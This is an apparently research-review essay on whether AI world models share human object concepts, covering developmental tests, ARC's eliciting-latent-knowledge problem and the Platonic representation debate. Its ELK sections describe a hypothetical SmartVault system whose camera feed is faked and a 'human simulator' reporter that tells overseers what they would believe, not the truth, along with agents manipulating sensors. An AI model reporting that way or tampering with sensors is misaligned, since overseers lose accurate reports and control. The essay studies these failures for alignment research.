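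Physics-IQ shows how large the effect of such training can be. In one comparison, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* trained versions of Cosmos 2.5 on the 66 experiments as filmed by the middle camera, then tested them on the same experiments filmed from the left and right. The table gives their scores from a single picture:

| Training | Ordinary model | Model with the registry |
|---|---|---|
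| No additional training | 31% | – |
| Other videos, with none from Physics-IQ | – | 34% |
| The same experiments from another angle | 41% | 51% |

The scores in the first two rows cover all three cameras, so they are not exactly comparable with the last row. Even so, changing the camera clearly did not make the experiments new. The paper used these scores only to compare network designs and kept Physics-IQ videos out of its main training data.

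Training can raise a model's score without teaching it anything like the concept being tested. In Xie and Alanwar's study, V-JEPA 2 scored higher on IntPhys after training on animations in which objects jumped to random places in every frame.

Infant experiments are convincing partly because infants have not practised with rotating screens. WROP's training clips are now public, and some of its scenarios closely follow Baillargeon's experiments. If future models learn from these clips, their success on other tests based on the same experiments will also be weaker evidence of object concepts. Testers would need to know what was in the training data or use unpublished scenarios.

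WROP's training on covered objects is reasonable if the goal is a robot that remembers a cup under a napkin. Training on a child's recordings is a better way to test whether a concept can develop from ordinary experience, because the test scenes remain new to the model. So far, though, that approach has worked better for separating visible objects than for remembering hidden ones.

Developers could combine the two by leaving whole scenarios out of the training. For example, they might train a model on WROP's screens and barriers, then test it on the 35 container scenarios, which use drawers, boxes and cups. They should also give the untrained model the same test, to show what the training added. A sharp drop in accuracy, like the one a network showed on AGENT when one type of trial was left out of its training, would mean that the model had mostly learned the training scenarios. If accuracy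 stayed high, the next step would be to connect the model to a planner and see whether the robot still puts its tray on the napkin.

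## Does sharing object concepts make goals safer to state?

A robot that remembers the cup under the napkin will crush fewer cups. Rane and colleagues make a larger claim, that people and machines need shared concepts before people can safely tell machines what they value. Applied to developmental tests, the argument has four premises:

1. People state goals in everyday concepts, such as "cup" and "broken".
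2. A model acts on whatever internal concept it links to those words.
3. Developmental tests reveal whether the model's concept matches the person's.
4. A match found in tests also holds in the situations that a capable planner brings about.

If all four are true, developers can test a model's concepts, and people can then state goals using those concepts and get what they meant. Otherwise, a model could pass every test and still misunderstand its instructions.

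### Goals that go beyond objects

Few instructions are only about objects. A host who asks a robot to clear the table also expects it to leave the plate of someone who is still eating. People care about consent, fairness, ownership and promises, which the infant tests don't cover. A robot could track every cup perfectly and still give one guest's cup to another, because who owns a cup doesn't affect where it is or what it can pass through.

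The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a reason why a model might not pick up such concepts by observing the world, using the chess pawn as an example. A piece of wood is a pawn because the players have committed themselves to a set of rules, and nobody would think of the concept without first having the game. Ownership and consent seem to work similarly, since they depend on practices that people maintain.

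The best reply is that these concepts depend on concepts of objects and agents. Suppose a guest agrees to a glass of juice, and someone replaces the juice with wine while she is out of the room. To recognize that she hasn't consented to wine, a robot has to work out what she saw and therefore what she believes. A model that ignores whether a door was open, as GPT-4o did in the false-belief videos, would get this wrong even if it could define consent well. Fairness can also depend on physical concepts, as in the example of the child and the adult dividing juice.

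Concepts of objects and agents are therefore necessary for many richer concepts, but not sufficient. Two people can agree about everything that happened in a dispute and still disagree about what would be fair. So a developer learns more about a model's concept of consent when the model fails a test of these basic concepts than when it passes. A failure identifies cases that the model will misjudge, while a pass leaves everything else about consent untested.

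People may not have to state such goals. ARC suggests that honest answers to even very narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful system. The system could keep people safe and informed, and leave questions of fairness to them. "Safe" and "informed" would still have to mean the same thing to the system as they do to people.

### From the word to the action

A model may link several internal states to one word and use them for different tasks. A robot might use one state to answer "Is there a cup?" and another to plan its movements. Testing the first state would then reveal little about what the robot will do.

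*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes a similar split in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Different models represented their inputs in similar ways, but the similarity did not extend to the later processing that produces an answer. Evidently, two systems can represent a situation in much the same way and still reach different decisions.

Researchers can check whether the state linked to a word affects behaviour by changing it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated a vector for each word, the direction in which a small push to a layer's activity most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Let u be the vector that the model uses to score the word at its output, and let J be a table of how small changes in the layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. The word's vector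 is

v = Jᵀu

The researchers subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text. They converted the result to the internal coordinates of a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, using a rotation they had fitted to other words. When they added the converted vector to the activity that represented a photograph of a dog, the model reported an elephant. The change affected only the region of the picture where they had added the vector.

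Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a model's internal activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses the information. Following Harding, they also require that changing the activity can make the model mistaken, because a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything. The elephant experiment meets this last requirement.

However, the vectors are defined by their effect on the model's words, so the experiment supports the premise for speech but doesn't test it for action. The equivalent experiment on a robot would add the "cup" vector to the model's activity for an empty patch of table and check whether the arm steers around that patch.

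### Translating or simulating

Even if a model acts on the concept behind its answers, a test may misidentify that concept. ARC's example is the SmartVault, an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search program picks the actions whose predicted video scores highest.

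Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, so the predicted video would show nothing wrong. Yet the predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict what the camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report this information.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part that answers questions using the predictor's internal activity, and to train it on scenes so simple that people know the right answers. ARC describes two kinds of reporter that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's activity that corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

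| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include scenes like the first two but not the third, because people would label the third wrongly. Both reporters therefore do equally well in training, but if people sometimes mislabel a simple scene, the simulator does better because it reproduces the mistake.

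Developmental tests that use questions have the same weakness. When a vision-language model answers that the cup is still under the napkin, the answer may reflect what its own world model contains or what a person would say. The tests can't distinguish these two kinds of model because their designers choose events whose outcome is clear to any attentive adult, and both kinds would answer correctly about those events.

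But infant tests were designed for subjects who can't answer questions, so they don't need a reporter. A surprise score is computed from a model's own predictions, and a planner's expectations can be inferred from where it puts the tray. This is the strongest argument for adapting infant methods instead of asking models what they know. These methods test only the part of the system that predicts, though, so anyone who wants to question the robot in words still depends on the reporter.

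For questions, testers can create scenes in which an observer would be wrong but the testers know the truth. They might remove the cup through a hole in the table, prop up the napkin with a wire frame, and give the model readings from a scale the observer can't see. If 20 of 100 scenes are like this, a simulator of that observer scores 80%, while a translator can still score 100%.

A simulator could also learn to imitate someone better informed, such as a person who has read the scale. ARC looks for such loopholes systematically. One researcher proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a plausible case in which it would still produce the wrong reporter. The last row of the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the others from the 2021 report:

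| Proposed remedy | How the human simulator could survive |
|---|---|
| Have people with AI assistants label harder scenes | It simulates those people, and is wrong only where they would be |
| Penalise complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating its activity is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | Simulating a person may be quick, and translating a predictor with 10¹³ parts may be slow |
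| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's activity | It uses that activity as a random number to choose among the answers a person would consider possible |

ARC deliberately uses a strict standard, rejecting a remedy if there is even one plausible counterexample. The counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a simulator. ARC found it plausible at first sight that training would produce a translator, because the predictor has already computed most of what is needed to understand the scene. A right answer is therefore only weak evidence of a shared concept, unless an observer would have got it wrong.

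### Automating the translation

For a large network, people would want a program to find the translation. De Blanc's search for a map between two corridors is a small example of automated ontology identification, but it works only if both ontologies are fully specified. A more ambitious program would take a predictor and a set of questions that people have answered, and produce a direct translator.

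Two guarantees would make such a program useful to a planner. First, its reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", so the planner can rely on every "yes". Second, the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't have labelled themselves.

Developers could add the newly answered case to the labelled set, run the program again to answer another, and keep going. If these guarantees held every time, they could eventually answer many difficult questions by starting from a limited set of simple ones.

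Some of the difficult questions depend on what people value. If a machine rebuilt a diamond, atom by atom, as its mirror image, the owner would have no reason to mind. A dog rebuilt the same way might seem healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. People's answers to simple questions about diamonds and dogs may not reveal this difference.

This puzzle doesn't prove that automated identification is impossible. A program could answer "unclear" in such cases, and a planner that accepts only a clear "yes" would avoid them. Clearing someone's table doesn't require classifying every possible arrangement of atoms. But the program would have to recognise which cases are unclear, and that may require some knowledge of what people care about.

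### Whether a match survives planning

A planner brings about scenes that testers did not choose. Suppose a model judges 300 randomly chosen scenes correctly. Its true error rate on such scenes could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a planner that considers 1,000 plans would misjudge about ten and, as with the napkin, could choose one because of the mistake. The error rate could be much higher for plans unlike anything in the test.

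The model's ontology may also change after the test, which is de Blanc's concern. In another of de Blanc's examples, designers give an agent the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the goal may no longer refer to anything. Designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, whose format stays the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent might manipulate its sensors, as could happen with the SmartVault's camera.

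The argument that a match between human and model concepts will last starts from researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, describes the hypothesis as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, separates this claim from a more specific one, that such summaries contain information that appears in many places at once.

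Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this second idea into a theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Bob's variable B accounts for everything that connects the observations, so for someone who knows B, neither observation gives any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B)

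Alice's variable A can be calculated from either observation alone:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Both observations contain the information in A, and B accounts for everything they have in common. A is therefore a function of B, so anyone who knew Bob's variable could work out Alice's. This still holds approximately if the two conditions are only approximately true.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas in equilibrium, whose temperature you can measure from any sizeable part of it. De Blanc's agent might therefore keep its goal if the designers defined that goal in terms of temperature instead of the movement of atoms, at least where the old and new physics make nearly the same predictions.

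The theorem also applies to the cup under the napkin. Let X₁ be the view before someone covers the cup and X₂ the view after they lift the napkin. If nobody moves the cup in between, either view reveals whether there is a cup. Any model that fully accounts for the connection between the views must contain that information in some form. On this reasoning, every sufficiently good predictor of such scenes needs an equivalent of object permanence, so it isn't peculiar to humans.

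The theorem leaves the question open for three reasons. Many models don't predict well enough to meet its conditions, including the version of V-JEPA 2 that lost track of a hidden ball within a fraction of a second. The function that turns B into A could also be extremely complicated, and developers would still have to find it. Finally, the theorem gives no guarantee about information that only one of the observations contains. If a crack in a cup is visible from the front but not from the side, a model could capture everything the two views have in common without representing the crack.

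### Whether models converge in practice

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a related claim about neural networks. It holds that as networks grow, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The main evidence comes from pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the k most similar pictures according to a vision model, and the k most similar captions according to a language model. The score is

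number of neighbours in common / k

If the two models agree on two of the ten nearest neighbours, for example, the score is 0.2.

Murphy and Brostow's experiments support the hypothesis. They compared how 23 language models arrange 1,456 words, using a measure on which 1 means the same arrangement and 0 means no relation. Models from different families averaged 0.78 in the late layers, and shuffling the words reduced this to 0.002. Rotated word vectors also worked on image classifiers that had never learned from text. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) likewise reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

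*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for idealised networks that learn to give similar internal summaries to paired inputs, such as two photographs of one scene or two captions for it. If the pairs link the same states of the world in every medium, the networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, even though no network is trained on another's data. The proof doesn't cover networks that predict the effects of an action, the kind a planner needs.

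Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) dispute how much the measurements show. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider layers raise some similarity scores even for unrelated networks, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the data many times to measure how much similarity chance alone would produce. Afterwards, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained.

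*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then looked for each picture's nearest neighbours among 15 million pictures. The original study had used only 1,024, so a picture's nearest neighbours often had little in common with it. With the larger collection, each model could find much closer matches. The vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matched it with others of the same make. The score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per picture to about one for every 12 pictures. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with these larger collections.

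Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. This may also limit what Murphy and Brostow's 0.78 shows. Their measure corrects for chance, but according to Koepke and colleagues, measures of this type mostly reflect coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis claims one of the strongest kinds of agreement based on evidence for one of the weakest.

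Some of the similarity may come from the networks' common design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a similarity of 0.864 between networks with random settings and 0.612 between trained ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that a similar arrangement doesn't establish what the representations are about, and calls for more attention to the tasks they serve.

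Broad agreement with human concepts makes the robot less likely to confuse cups with bowls. But a planner's choice can depend on whether a cup is intact or cracked, or whether it is near the edge of the table or just past it. The evidence for convergence is weakest for such details.

Agreement between models is also different from agreement with people. The post *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current systems converge on the world as people record it, at human scale and with human instruments, and that this doesn't make alignment easier. A bias towards human records might still help models follow instructions about everyday objects such as cups, but it gives little reason to expect them to agree with people about things that people have never recorded.

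### Concepts people lack

More capable systems may develop concepts that no person has, but *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that this is unlikely for everyday objects. There may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use, so a system that already does this reliably has no reason to change its concept of a dog as it becomes more capable. The essay predicts new concepts in physics and mathematics, where people also keep replacing old concepts with more useful ones, and in specialised activities for which nobody has needed concepts yet.

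If that is right, concepts such as "cup" are among the safest for stating a goal. A planner could still be dangerous if it used unfamiliar concepts to bring about familiar-looking results. In one of ARC's examples, a system exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. Similarly, a robot that fully shared the human concept of a cup could choose a plan whose steps nobody could check.

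One reply is that an unfamiliar mechanism matters only if it eventually affects something people understand, such as their health or their ability to switch the machine off. A goal stated in ordinary terms would then cover the harm without naming its cause. This works if the system foresees the effect and reports it honestly, but not if the mechanism first damages the cameras or the judgement of the people watching. Whether a model translates or simulates therefore matters even if it has ordinary object concepts.

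### Finding a mismatch and reducing it

Developmental tests can detect some mismatches, but detecting a mismatch doesn't remove it. Different failures also call for different repairs:

| Test result | Likely fault | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The surprise score doesn't rise when a hidden cup vanishes | The world model loses hidden objects | Improve its memory, and meanwhile have the robot look under covers before it puts anything down |
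| Predictions are right, but answers about the same scenes are wrong | The words have a poor link to the world model | Repair that link and leave the world model alone |
| Answers are right, but the robot still puts the tray on the napkin | The planner doesn't use what the answers draw on | Change the relevant internal activity and see whether the plan changes |
| Ordinary scenes are right, but altered twins are wrong (concept hacking) | The model relies on a shortcut | Train on more varied pairs, then test with new kinds of scene |

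A single failed test rarely identifies the fault. Poor visual perception of the cup would produce several of these results, so the developer should check perception first.

Training on the failed scenes is the quickest way to raise the score but, as with V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys, a higher score needn't mean that the model has learned the concept. Balestriero and LeCun offer a more general way to bring representations closer together by training on pairs that show the same scene in different ways. With this method, a language network of 109 million parameters agreed with a vision model on only 18.4% of nearest neighbours, though this was higher than the 15.4% for a language model of 72 billion parameters.

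Their method also has a drawback for robots, because it teaches a network to ignore whatever differs between two views of a scene, including the camera's position. They point out that a system guided by a camera has to keep track of that position. Reducing the mismatch between pictures and words could therefore remove information that the planner needs.

A developer who can't repair a concept may still be able to avoid the cases where it fails. If a robot's concept of a cup includes only visible cups, a host with six cups who wants the table cleared can ask for six cups in plain view on the kitchen counter, rather than a table with no cups on it. The robot and the host agree about visible cups, so the robot can no longer succeed by covering a cup.
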